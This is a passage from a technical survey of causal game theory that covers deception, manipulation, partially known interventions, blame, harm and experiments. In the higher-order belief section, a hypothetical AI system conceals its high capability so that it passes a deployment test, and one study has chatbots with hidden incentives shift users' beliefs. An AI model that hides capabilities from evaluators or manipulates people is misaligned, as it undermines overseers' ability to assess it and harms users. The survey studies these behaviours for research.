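In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes and collects 10. If we evaluate actions as though the person always stayed on the path, pushing achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent can still take the short path, and does.

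Designers can choose the default by simulating a policy they trust, forecasting how Z would change by itself, or freezing Z at its current value. Everitt and colleagues' proposal to reward predicted clicks freezes Z. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't generally determine the value of the objective, because it combines the results of two different actions in the same history. Designers then need a simulator or further assumptions.

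Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when recommendations were random. Removing a program's incentive to influence people makes it safe only if its accidental influence is harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They know of no way to prove stability in general.

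Cutting the link from an agent's action to another player's decision also fails when the agent's payoff depends only on that decision. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, cut this link when training a signaller in the game above. Only the direct payoff remained, so the signaller learned to retreat when weak. By our arithmetic, honesty lowers its average payoff by 0.1 and raises the opponent's by 0.1. But in their other game, a signaller knows a number from 0 to 2 that a second player has to guess, and its payoff depends only on the guess. One time in ten, it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. Cutting the link left this signaller with no payoff to learn from.

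They compared this with shielding, which starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only if the new policy does not meet the definition of deception in any setting. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games.

The job market has the same problem. In the version where university costs lazy workers 6 and only hard-working people go, the firm earns 3/2 per applicant. Workers with a path-specific objective that ignores the firm's decision would consider only the cost of university, so nobody would go. The firm would then hire everybody and earn 1/2, because an objective designed to prevent deception would have removed an honest signal.

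### Manipulation

Manipulation need not involve false beliefs. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane, for example, can tell you about real, recent crashes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Pfeffer and Gal use "manipulation" for a different notion. Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features, some of which a causal game can express better than others.

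| Feature | Meaning | In a causal game |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward in training | Instrumental control incentive |
| Intent | The system influences the person systematically, in pursuit of some objective | The definitions of intention above |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them | No direct counterpart |
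| Harm | The person is worse off than they would otherwise have been | A counterfactual, once someone chooses what to compare with |

An incentive to influence people is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model may learn manipulative phrases from the text it imitates, without any reward for influencing people, and a weakly trained system may never act on an incentive it has. Intentional influence is also not always objectionable. A program that picks mathematics exercises for students would be useless if it had no incentive to change what they know.

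To judge harm, one has to specify what would have happened without the system. For a recommender, the alternative could be random posts, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all, and the same change in a user's opinions may count as harm relative to one alternative but not another.

Causal games represent covertness poorly because agents in a Nash equilibrium respond to the policies that the others actually follow. The opponent in the signalling game doesn't know whether this signaller is weak, but its response takes into account that weak signallers defend too. A person who has no idea that a program is trying to influence them doesn't account for its policy in this way. The nearest equivalent in a causal game is a secret change to the program's policy, but real people may understand part of what a program is doing.

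Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, influence that people know about and accept is persuasion, and influence they know about but don't accept is coercion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the Act's terms on manipulation, argues against tying manipulation so closely to covertness. It says covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but that relying on it sometimes backfires.

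A game in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) shows how much this choice matters. Two teams each consist of a human and an AI assistant that learns the human's preferences from what the human says. Each assistant can make 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each of two types. One assistant threatens to destroy all the vaccines unless the other team's human misstates their preferences, which would teach that human's assistant the wrong goal. Ward and colleagues call this manipulation, but the threat is made openly, so in Carroll and colleagues' terms it is closer to coercion.

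The proposed remedy is to build in the assumption that people want similar things. Suppose a human values a vaccine of the first type at θ and one of the second at 1 − θ, and that the two humans' values of θ differ by at most 1/18. If they prefer different types, both values lie within 1/18 of 1/2. Ninety vaccines of one type are then worth at most 90 · 5/9 = 50 to either human, which is no better than 50 of each type. The other human's honest answer therefore helps the first assistant decide what to make, and a threat would remove that information. But the assumption may be false, and an assistant that values the other human's answers might interrogate that human instead.

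### Checking the definitions

Inferring belief from behaviour can mean treating a gamble as a belief. In the job-market equilibrium where everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates, the firm would hire a worker it knew to be hard-working and reject one it knew to be lazy. So when it hires a lazy graduate, it counts as falsely believing that the worker is hard-working. The lazy worker went to university to get the job, and would also have gone if they were hard-working. All three conditions for deception hold, although the firm knows that half of all graduates are lazy and loses nothing on average by hiring them all. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a graded measure of belief might be more precise, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

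Whether an outcome counts as intentional also depends on the graph. In an example from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis seems to have killed his uncle intentionally if the graph treats the uncle and the pedestrian as one variable, but not if it represents Louis's own beliefs. It is hard to find out which graph matches an AI system's beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues add that the system may not divide the world into the same variables as people do.

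Finally, the definitions take a lot of computation to check. Sahbane and colleagues' shield examines every setting. The signalling game has two and the guessing game has six, but twenty independent yes-or-no variables would give more than a million. The minimality requirement also means trying smaller sets of outcomes and settings. Ward and colleagues considered this infeasible even for CoinRun, so they tested only whether the coin was a sufficient reason by itself.

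Recent work on chatbots instead measures the effect on people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that reveals manipulative tactics to users while they talk to a manipulative model. The paper measures how far users' beliefs shift, following a study by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. Belief shift is easier to measure than acceptance, and it captures changes in confidence that don't affect any decision. But the hidden incentive appears to be built into these experiments, so they show how effective a manipulative model is, but not whether a model would become manipulative by itself.

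## Interventions that only some agents know about, 2024 to 2026

In the 2023 framework, either every agent knows about an intervention before choosing a policy, or none does. But in many real cases, only some agents know. For example, a worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has new hiring quotas that it keeps from the worker. Mishra and colleagues, who give this example, extend the theory so that each agent can know about any subset of the interventions.

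### Four basic interventions

Mishra and colleagues build every intervention from four basic ones:

1. Replace the rule that produces one of the game's variables, possibly with different arrows into it. Secretly sending workers to university by lottery is a change of this kind.
2. Replace a mechanism, which means changing probabilities or payoffs, or changing the rationality relation behind a decision rule.
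3. Add a variable, with its arrows.
4. Remove a variable, with its arrows.

Adding or deleting an arrow, as when the seller learns an item's quality, means replacing the rule of the variable the arrow points to. Restoring the old rule undoes a change. The list is longer than necessary, because replacing a variable's rule has the same effect as removing the variable and adding a new version of it.

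Mishra and colleagues prove that the list is sound and complete. They define an intervention as anything that turns the probability distributions that rational play can produce in one game into those of another. The list is sound because each of the four operations is, by its definition, an intervention. It is complete because one can build any intervention from the four, by adding all the variables of the new game, removing all the variables of the old one, and giving each decision its new rationality relation.

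Because the four operations are complete, a method that can handle them can handle every intervention. These interventions need not be small or practical, since the same procedure would turn the job market into a game of poker.

### Solving a game that looks different to different agents

Mishra and colleagues also prove that one can always arrange the changes in a sequence so that, for each agent, there is a point at which the game looks exactly as it does to that agent. In their proof, we make the changes that one agent knows about, undo them, make the changes that the next agent knows about, and so on. The sequence is a way of calculating and need not match the order of events. The calculation goes like this:

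1. Make the next changes in the sequence.
2. Find a rational outcome of the game as it now stands, keeping any policies that are already fixed.
3. Fix the policies of the agents who see the game in this state, and return to step 1 if any agent still has no policy.
4. Once every agent has a policy, put all the real changes into effect and compute the result.

Unlike the procedure above, the paper's algorithm fixes agents' policies just before making the changes that those agents are supposed to know about. This contradicts the paper's own examples, so Mishra and colleagues probably meant the order above. Their algorithm also picks one rational outcome at random in each round, so a single run gives one possible answer rather than the whole set.

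### Who hears about a higher fine

A small inspection game shows how much an intervention's effect depends on which agents know about it. A potential offender gains 2 from an offence if there is no inspection, pays a fine F if there is one, and earns 0 by not offending. An inspection costs the inspector 1, and catching an offence earns the inspector 4.

Let q be the probability of an inspection and r the probability of an offence. There is no equilibrium in which either side always does the same thing, so both must be indifferent:

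$$2(1-q) - Fq = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; q = \frac{2}{2+F}, \qquad\qquad 4r - 1 = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; r = \frac14$$

With a fine of 2, the inspector inspects half the time and the offender offends a quarter of the time. The government then raises the fine to 6.

| Who knows about the higher fine | Probability of inspection | Probability of an offence | Offender's payoff | Inspector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
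| Nobody | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| Only the offender | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Only the inspector | anything from 0 to 1 | 1/4 | −3/2 to 1/2 | 0 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

If only the offender knows about the heavier penalty, the inspector keeps inspecting half the time. An offence would now earn 2 · 1/2 − 6 · 1/2 = −2 on average, so the offender stops. If both know, the inspector can inspect half as often, and the offender offends as much as before. George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that in games like this, heavier penalties change how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it. The offence rate depends on the inspector's payoffs because it must leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. If catching an offence were worth 8 to the inspector, the rate would fall to 1/8.

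If only the inspector knows about the change, the offender still offends a quarter of the time, so any inspection rate is a best response for the inspector. The game had a single equilibrium before the change, but the inspection rate is no longer uniquely determined.

The government would therefore like only offenders to hear about the fine. This probably wouldn't work for long, since an inspector who never catches anyone will start to inspect less. The model lets each agent choose a policy only once and leaves out such learning.

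When each side knows about a change that the other doesn't, the method's result can depend on whose policy we fix first. Suppose only the offender knows that the fine is now 6, and only the inspector knows that a catch is now worth 8. If we fix the offender's policy first, the offender offends a quarter of the time, and the inspector always inspects because a catch is now worth enough to justify it. If we fix the inspector's policy first, the inspector inspects half the time and the offender never offends. This happens because the agent who chooses second responds to the other's actual policy, which reflects a change the second agent isn't supposed to know about. Mishra and colleagues' proof takes the agents in numerical order, and the numbering is arbitrary.

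### Gaining by committing

An agent can sometimes gain by fixing its own policy and letting others see it. Mishra and colleagues use an example by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer, in which a leader chooses T or B and a follower chooses L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
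| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader earns 1 more by playing T than B, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to B, the follower prefers R, the leader gets 3, and the follower also does better.

In a causal game, this commitment is an intervention on the leader's decision rule, so the leader can no longer respond to the follower. The commitment must be binding because, once the follower has settled on R, the leader would rather play T and get 4.

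The leader does even better by committing to a coin toss between T and B. The follower still prefers R, and the leader gets 3.5. The best commitment is to play T two thirds of the time, which gives the leader 11/3. The follower is then indifferent, so the leader must either rely on the follower choosing R or play T slightly less often.

If the leader commits to B and the follower doesn't know, the follower keeps playing L and the leader gets 1. Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff in this case as 2, which is what the leader gets without any commitment. A secret commitment can't help the leader, for the same reason that secretly sending a worker to university never helps the worker.

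The inspector's commitment can be bad for everyone else, because an inspector who gains only from catches has no reason to deter offenses. With the fine at 2, the inspector could publicly commit to inspecting slightly less than half the time. The offender would then always offend, and the inspector would earn almost 3/2 instead of 0.

### Steering a group through one agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to programs that learn together. When several programs train at once, they may settle on a poor equilibrium, and guiding all of them can be impractical, for example when cars from different makers merge onto a motorway. Liu and colleagues ask whether guiding one is enough.

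In the simplest example, two companies share a warehouse. If both organize it to save space, each gets 9, and if both organize it for speed, each gets 5. If they differ, the company that saves space gets 3 and the other gets 6. There are two equilibria, one where both save space and one where both choose speed. If an intervention makes company A save space and company B knows about it, B does best to save space too. If B doesn't know and expects A to choose speed, B chooses speed and A gets 3.

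In their experiments, Liu and colleagues let the programs keep learning during the intervention, so it is pre-policy. They choose one program by hand, give it an extra goal that doesn't conflict with the shared task, and add a new variable with an arrow into its decision. A small neural network sets this variable based on what the program observes and how well it is meeting the extra goal. The network and the program train together on the sum of the task reward and a reward for the extra goal.

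Liu and colleagues tested this in two settings, running each experiment five times. In one, three agents have to spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the chosen agent gets an extra reward for being near a particular landmark. The other is a two-player version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. The extra goal in Hanabi is to follow a convention that human players use, such as giving priority to hints that stop a partner from discarding a valuable 5.

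| What the programs receive | Performance on the task | Extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward and network for one program | High | Reached |
| Extra reward only, for one program | Lower | Reached |
| Extra reward and network for every program | About as high | Often missed |

With the intervention, programs that learned separately did about as well as programs whose training was coordinated centrally. Liu and colleagues had predicted this from Koller and Milch's relevance graph, where the intervention removes the loop between the agents' decision rules. The method also beat two existing methods that give every program an extra reward. That comparison is less informative because those two methods had no access to the human convention, which may explain much of the advantage.

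Liu and colleagues conclude that the Hanabi players reached the intended equilibrium because the extra reward was high and stable. But this reward measures how well the players follow the convention, and establishing an equilibrium would require checking that neither player could gain by changing its policy. Their theorem is also weaker than the experiments might suggest, since it shows only that some intervention does no harm, which is true because one can always do nothing, and that a best intervention exists if a continuity assumption holds. The method needs a correct diagram of the game, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to draw for realistic systems, and they tested it only on groups of two or three agents.

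### Designing the rules of a game

Mechanism design means choosing rules that lead self-interested agents to a desired result. Mishra and colleagues suggest treating it as a search for a suitable causal intervention. The designer can state the desired result as a property of the mechanised graph or as a condition on the outcomes.

As an example of a graph property, Mishra and colleagues ask for a firm whose hiring rule doesn't depend on which workers go to university. One could dictate the hiring rule, but they think this goes against the spirit of mechanism design, which leaves agents free to choose. Hiding the degree from the firm also works, because it deletes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's. In our example, a firm that can't see degrees hires everybody, so nobody pays for university and the worker earns 5. This is now the only equilibrium, and it was the best of the original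 equilibria for the worker. Mishra and colleagues also propose measuring how robust a dependence between rules is by the smallest number of variables one has to intervene on to remove it.

A condition on outcomes has to allow for a game having several equilibria. Mishra and colleagues want to raise a worker's chance of getting a job, so they require the worst equilibrium after the intervention to be at least as good as the best one before it. They meet this condition by moving the game to a town where everyone is hard-working, so every worker gets a job. In the worst equilibrium before the move, half of the hard-working workers go to university and 17/20 of all workers get a job (the paper gives 9/10). Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that governments can rarely change people's temperaments. Hiding the degree also meets the condition and is easier to do.

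A designer can also tell only some agents about a new rule, but this can make the outcome worse. Suppose two prisoners, Alice and Bob, each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The designer cancels the sentences for mutual cooperation and tells only Alice. In the game Alice now sees, both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. Bob knows only the old game, so he defects. If Alice is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the two serve an average of 4.5 years in total, up from 4 in the original game.

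This works only if Alice thinks Bob has heard about the change too. If she knows he hasn't, she expects him to defect, so she does best to defect as well, and the total stays at 4. Mishra and colleagues give 4.5 in both cases, but their own method gives that total only when Alice wrongly thinks Bob has heard.

### When agents disagree about the game itself

A model must include what agents believe about the game and about each other's beliefs to represent Alice's mistake directly. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) provides such a model, using Koller and Milch's influence diagrams. In its example, a human tests an AI system and decides whether to deploy it. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and otherwise low. The system reports high or low, and it is wrong about what the human is testing.

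| | The real game | The game the system believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human tests | Honesty | Dangerous capability |
| Human can see the capability | Yes | No |
| Human's payoff from deploying | 1 if the report is honest, −5 if not | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| System's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | The same |

In the game the system believes it is playing, one equilibrium is that the system always reports low capability and the human deploys it whenever it reports this. The human would earn 0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 5 = 0.4 on average. In the real game, the human sees the system's capability and deploys it only if it is honest. A highly capable system therefore hides its capability and fails the test. This pair of strategies is not an equilibrium of either game.

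The model is a set of possible games, one of which is marked as real. Each game has a diagram and, for every agent, probabilities for which game is real. Two games are enough here, the real one and an imagined one. In the real game, the human is certain that the two are playing the real game, while the system is certain that they are playing the imagined one. In the imagined game, both are certain that they are playing the imagined one. Following these beliefs from game to game shows what each agent thinks the other thinks, to any depth.

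Like Hammond and colleagues, economists usually assume a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities and update on what they know. Their beliefs then differ only if their information differs. That assumption fails here because the system gives the real game probability 0 in both games. A common prior would have to do the same, and then the human could not be certain of the real game.

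If an agent thinks that its version of the game is common knowledge, one way to predict its behaviour is to solve that version and read off its policy. Suppose the firm in the job market wrongly believes that only a quarter of workers are hard-working, and thinks that everybody agrees. It then follows its policy from one of the two equilibria for that share. A worker who knows the truth and knows what the firm believes earns 0 if the firm's policy is to hire at most one graduate in five, and 1/2 on average if its policy is to hire two in five. If the firm had the right belief, the worker would earn at least 7/2. In the case of the two secrets in the inspection game, the same approach predicts that the offender offends a quarter of the time and the inspector inspects half the time.

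Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their model has a Nash equilibrium when the number of games and actions is finite and agents forget nothing. But they consider Nash equilibrium a poor prediction. The human knows that the imagined game is not real, so nothing the human would do in it affects the human's expected payoff. Nash equilibrium permits any behaviour there, even deploying at random, yet the system has to base its choice on that behaviour. If the human in the imagined game deployed only systems that report high capability, it would be an equilibrium for the system always to report high. But the system believes that the human is rational and would never deploy systems this way.

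Their alternative assumes that agents reason about each other to a limited depth. One computes an agent's best response at the deepest level, where it takes the others' policies as given, then uses that response at the level above, and so on up to the real game. For example, suppose the system thinks that the human expects honest reports and so would deploy only systems that report low capability. The system then always reports low. The human in the real game foresees this and deploys the system only if the report is true.

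The answer depends on where the reasoning starts. If the system thought the human expected random reports, the human would learn nothing from them and would always deploy, again for an average of 0.4. The system would then have no reason to prefer one report to another, so the method would not predict which one it gives. The method also can't predict how an agent would respond to an observation unless the agent gives some probability to a game that could produce that observation.

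Foxabbott and colleagues define these games and their solutions, but not interventions on them. We can still use their example to compare a misled system with one that the human has told what the test is for. The misled system earns 0.8 on average and the human earns 0.9. The informed system knows the real game and reports honestly, and each of them earns 1.

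## Causes, blame and harm when several agents act

After an accident, people ask who caused it and how much each person is to blame. To answer either question, we compare what happened with what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. When several agents were involved, we also have to make an assumption about what the others would have done.

### Two fires, either of them enough

Two campers, Carol and Dan, each leave a campfire burning, and the forest burns down. Either fire alone would have been enough. The usual legal test is whether the forest would have burned but for Carol's fire. It would have, because of Dan's. The same is true of Dan's fire, so by this test neither of them caused the damage.

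Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation, meaning that one particular event caused another, which handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Take a structural causal model with known background values, and let X be one or more of its variables. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ under three conditions:

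1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of variables that we may hold at the values w they actually had, such that φ would not have happened: $[X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Changing Carol's fire alone never saves the forest, whichever other variables we hold fixed at their actual values. Changing both fires does, so the two fires together are the cause and each is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition also let the variables held fixed, W, take values they did not actually have, within limits. Carol's fire was then a cause by itself, because one could suppose that Dan's fire was out. But these versions gave strange results in other cases. If A beats B by 17 votes to 2, for example, adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes B's two voters causes of A's victory.

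Holding variables at their actual values matters when one possible cause takes effect before another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If the model has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, we can hold it at its actual value, no hit, and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument makes Billy's throw a cause. If we leave out the variables for whose rock hits, the model has the same form as the campfire example, and Suzy's throw is only part of a cause.

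Halpern considers this dependence on the chosen variables a feature, and admits he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares twelve formal definitions, one of them equivalent to his.

### Degrees of blame

Causation in this sense ignores what people knew and what it would have cost them to act differently. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner took account of both in 2018 with a degree of blameworthiness. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, give it in a slightly simpler form. For an agent who took action a and could have taken a′, the degree is

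$$\max\big(0,\;P(\varphi \mid do(a)) - P(\varphi \mid do(a'))\big)\cdot\frac{N-\max\big(c(a')-c(a),\,0\big)}{N}$$

P gives the agent's own probabilities, and c(a) is the expected cost of a. N is larger than any of the costs, and a smaller N makes costs count for more. Blame falls in proportion to cost, so an alternative that costs nearly N leaves almost no blame. The overall degree of blame for a is the largest value for any alternative. We can also use the beliefs that the agent ought to have had, as for a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive.

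Suppose Carol thought that Dan would leave his fire burning with probability 0.9. Putting out her own would have cost her 10, and N is 100. The forest was certain to burn if she left her fire burning, and had a 90% chance of burning if she put it out. Her degree of blame is 0.1 · (100 − 10)/100 = 0.09.

The more careless she expects Dan to be, the less she is to blame, which seems wrong if Dan can reason in the same way. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of 100 fishermen on a lake where overfishing by ten people is enough to kill all the fish. Each fisherman believes, correctly, that at least ten others will overfish. Each therefore has a degree of blame close to 0 for something that they clearly did together.

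Friedenberg and Halpern's remedy is to work out the blame of groups first. A group's alternatives are the situations it could have brought about by coordinating, and its costs include the cost of coordinating. Fishermen who share no language could hardly have coordinated, so they get little blame even as a group. They then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members. Each member's share is the average amount by which their joining raises the group's blame, taken over every order in which the members could be added one at a time.

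Suppose Carol and Dan could have arranged to put out both fires at an extra cost of 20 in total. Together they have a degree of blame of 1 · 0.8 = 0.8. Carol alone has 0.09, as before. Dan alone has 0, because Carol's fire was burning anyway. The shares are

$$\text{Carol: } \tfrac12(0.09) + \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) = 0.445 \qquad \text{Dan: } \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0.8-0.09) = 0.355$$

Carol's share is about five times her individual degree. Dan's share is smaller than hers because we used Carol's beliefs, and she thought he might put his fire out.

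In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that needed four votes, although everybody agreed that passing it would be better. One member who voted no thought that each of the others was 60% likely to vote yes, and that pressure from all seven members would have raised each one's likelihood to 95%. Given her beliefs, the group's degree of blame is 0.39 and her share is 0.073. If she had voted yes, her share would still have been 0.022, because she could also have put pressure on the others.

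The shares always add up to the group's blame, but not everyone accepts that they should. Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility may be impossible to divide, much as one can't say how much of a stew's flavour comes from each ingredient.

### Whether the others may respond

In an example from Halpern, whether an action caused an outcome depends on what we hold fixed about another person. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote was an actual cause of survival. If we instead hold the assassin's rule fixed, there would have been no poison without the antidote, and the victim would have survived anyway. Halpern notes that calling the antidote a cause here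 is counterintuitive.

Hammond and colleagues adapt the degree of blameworthiness to structural causal games by holding the other agents' policies fixed and deriving costs from the agent's payoffs. In their example, a robot that moves quickly has a 1/3 chance of breaking something. Moving slowly would have given it the same payoff with no chance of breakage, so its degree of blame is 1/3. A second robot patrols only when it sees the first one moving quickly, so its action can change even though its policy is held fixed.

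They also suggest blaming an agent for how others would have adapted their policies. This matters a lot in the inspection game with a fine of 2, where the offender offends a quarter of the time. We can ask whether the inspector is to blame for the offences, and whether the government is to blame for not setting the fine at 6.

| Alternative | Who adapts to it | Probability of an offence | Reduction from 1/4 |
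|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector always inspects | Nobody | 1/4 | 0 |
| Inspector always inspects | Offender | 0 | 1/4 |
| Government sets the fine at 6 | Nobody | 1/4 | 0 |
| Government sets the fine at 6 | Offender | 0 | 1/4 |
| Government sets the fine at 6 | Offender and inspector | 1/4 | 0 |

The inspector bears no blame for the offences if the offender's policy is fixed, but bears some if the offender would have known about the inspections. Always inspecting would have cost the inspector 1, so with N = 4 the degree of blame for this alternative is 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/16. Inspecting slightly more than half the time would have deterred offences just as well for about half the cost, which raises the degree of blame to almost 7/32.

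The government is to blame only if the offender would have adapted to the higher fine and the inspector would not.

It seems reasonable to let the other agents respond when the alternative is a standing practice they would have known about, and to hold their policies fixed when it is a single act. An inspector who stayed home one afternoon did not cause that afternoon's offence, but an inspectorate known for rarely inspecting may well be to blame for the offence rate. If the altered game has several equilibria, the degree of blame can also have several values.

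### From a causal model to a game played in steps

Halpern defines causes, while others hold a group responsible for an outcome if the group had a strategy to prevent it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two approaches by turning a causal model into a game played in steps.

In an example from Kerkhove and colleagues, a car with a distracted driver approaches an obstacle. The obstacle detector sends a signal, the driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The method first marks which variables belong to agents, here the driver, the detector and the assistant. An agent moves after the agents whose variables influence its own, so the driver and the detector move together and the assistant moves after them. Each move is an intervention that sets the agent's variable, and the equations determine everything else. The result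 is a tree with one starting state, four states after the first step and eight after the second.

When all agents follow their equations, the game reproduces what actually happened. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that if some agents deviate while the rest follow their equations, the game ends in the state that the causal model gives when we set the deviating agents' variables to the values they chose. For example, if the detector stays silent, the assistant follows its equation and drives on, and the car hits the obstacle.

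They conclude that a group's choices are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent the outcome while everyone else followed the equations. For example, the detector's signal was a but-for cause of the safe passage, and the detector had a strategy that would have prevented it. For causes that require holding other variables fixed, the same result applies to a game built from the model with those variables fixed, so one has to know which variables to fix before building the game.

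Inferring causes from strategies needs more care, because the proof leaves out Halpern's third condition. For example, the driver and the detector together also had a strategy that leads to a collision, in which the driver drives on and the detector stays silent. But their joint choices are not a cause, because the detector's choice alone was enough.

A further version, which lets the agents in W join the group, has another gap. Its proof assumes that the agents in W repeat their actual moves, although the group's strategy may change them. For example, Carol and Dan could have saved the forest together, but this doesn't make Carol's fire a cause when Dan's fire is held burning.

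This game has no payoffs, so it shows what groups of agents can bring about, but not what they would choose. In a structural causal game, agents may respond to a change with new rules, but here the other agents always follow their equations. The offender in the inspection game would therefore offend at the same rate however often the inspector announced inspections. Kerkhove and colleagues say that one could add payoffs. Their construction also covers only models without chance or loops, and only one setting of the background variables at a time.

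Other tests of responsibility do not assume that the other agents follow any rule. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) describes a common one, in which an agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if it had a strategy to avoid that outcome whatever the others did. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) states the test for agents who move in turn, taking earlier moves as given. Carol could not prevent Dan from leaving a fire, and Dan could not undo hers, so neither is responsible under this test. This is called a responsibility gap.

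In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) make the opposite assumption, that agents outside a group do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. They divide responsibility by the Shapley value, which gives Carol and Dan 1/2 each. In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The first gets a share of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of preventing the crash. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because it is the probability that both would have failed to stop even if they had braked.

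### Harm and its default

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm by how much better off somebody would have been under a default action $\bar a$. If they would have been no better off, the harm is zero. The expected harm of an action a is

$$E\big[\max(0,\;U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

where both payoffs belong to the same person with the same background. In the medical example, ordering the drug for everybody lowers survival by 15 percentage points. But 22.5% of patients die on the drug and would have lived without it, while 7.5% are saved by it. If survival is worth 1 and the default is no drug, the expected harm is 0.225.

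The default is one of the inputs, and the paper gives no general method for choosing it. Using the same default everywhere, or counting any alternative as the default, gives counterintuitive results. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being instead, partly to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. Suppose somebody considers giving a friend a present but keeps it. The friend would have been better off with the present, but most people would not call this harm unless the friend had some claim to it. The paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default, as they do about euthanasia.

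When the default is another agent's strategy, it may not be unique, because the game can have several equilibria. Suppose one firm in the job market uses a program that rejects a worker without a degree, and we compare this with what a recruiter at another firm would have done. The worker got nothing and would have got 5 with a job. The expected harm is 5 if recruiters follow the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university, 4 if they follow the one in which half of the hard workers go, and anything from 0 to 3 if they follow one in which everybody goes.

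We also have to decide what the recruiter knows. If a lottery now determines who goes to university, a recruiter who hasn't heard of it still follows one of these rules. A recruiter who has heard of it would hire everybody, and the harm would be 5.

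## Estimating effects from data when agents adapt

The examples so far specified the payoffs and probabilities. A government that wants to know whether university helps people doesn't have these numbers, but it can run a trial. It picks some workers at random, sends half of them to university and compares how the two halves do.

Suppose the government runs this trial in a job market where everybody normally goes to university. The trial is too small for the firm to notice, so the firm still hires every graduate and at most three in five non-graduates. Workers sent to university get 7/2 on average and those kept at home get at most 3, so the trial shows that university raises a worker's payoff by at least 1/2. But if the government openly kept everybody at home, the firm would hire them all and they would get 5, which is 3/2 more on average than if it openly sent everybody to university.

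The trial correctly estimates the effect of university on one worker. But the Lucas critique applies to the trial too. Both groups face the same hiring rule, so the trial can't show what happens when the firm's rule changes.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) makes the same point about tuition subsidies. Let V(a, c) be the share of people who enrol when graduates earn a premium of a and college costs c. A small trial of a subsidy p measures

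$$V(a(0),\, c-p) - V(a(0),\, c)$$

where a(0) is the premium without the subsidy. If everybody gets the subsidy, more people graduate, the premium falls to a(p), and enrolment rises by less than the trial suggests. Heckman, Lochner and Taber discussed a case in 1998 where ignoring this makes the estimate wrong by an order of magnitude.

One remedy is to randomize whole towns, each with its own firms and workers. This works only if people rarely trade or take jobs outside their town, and it leaves the researcher with far fewer units to compare.

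### Experiments in a market with prices

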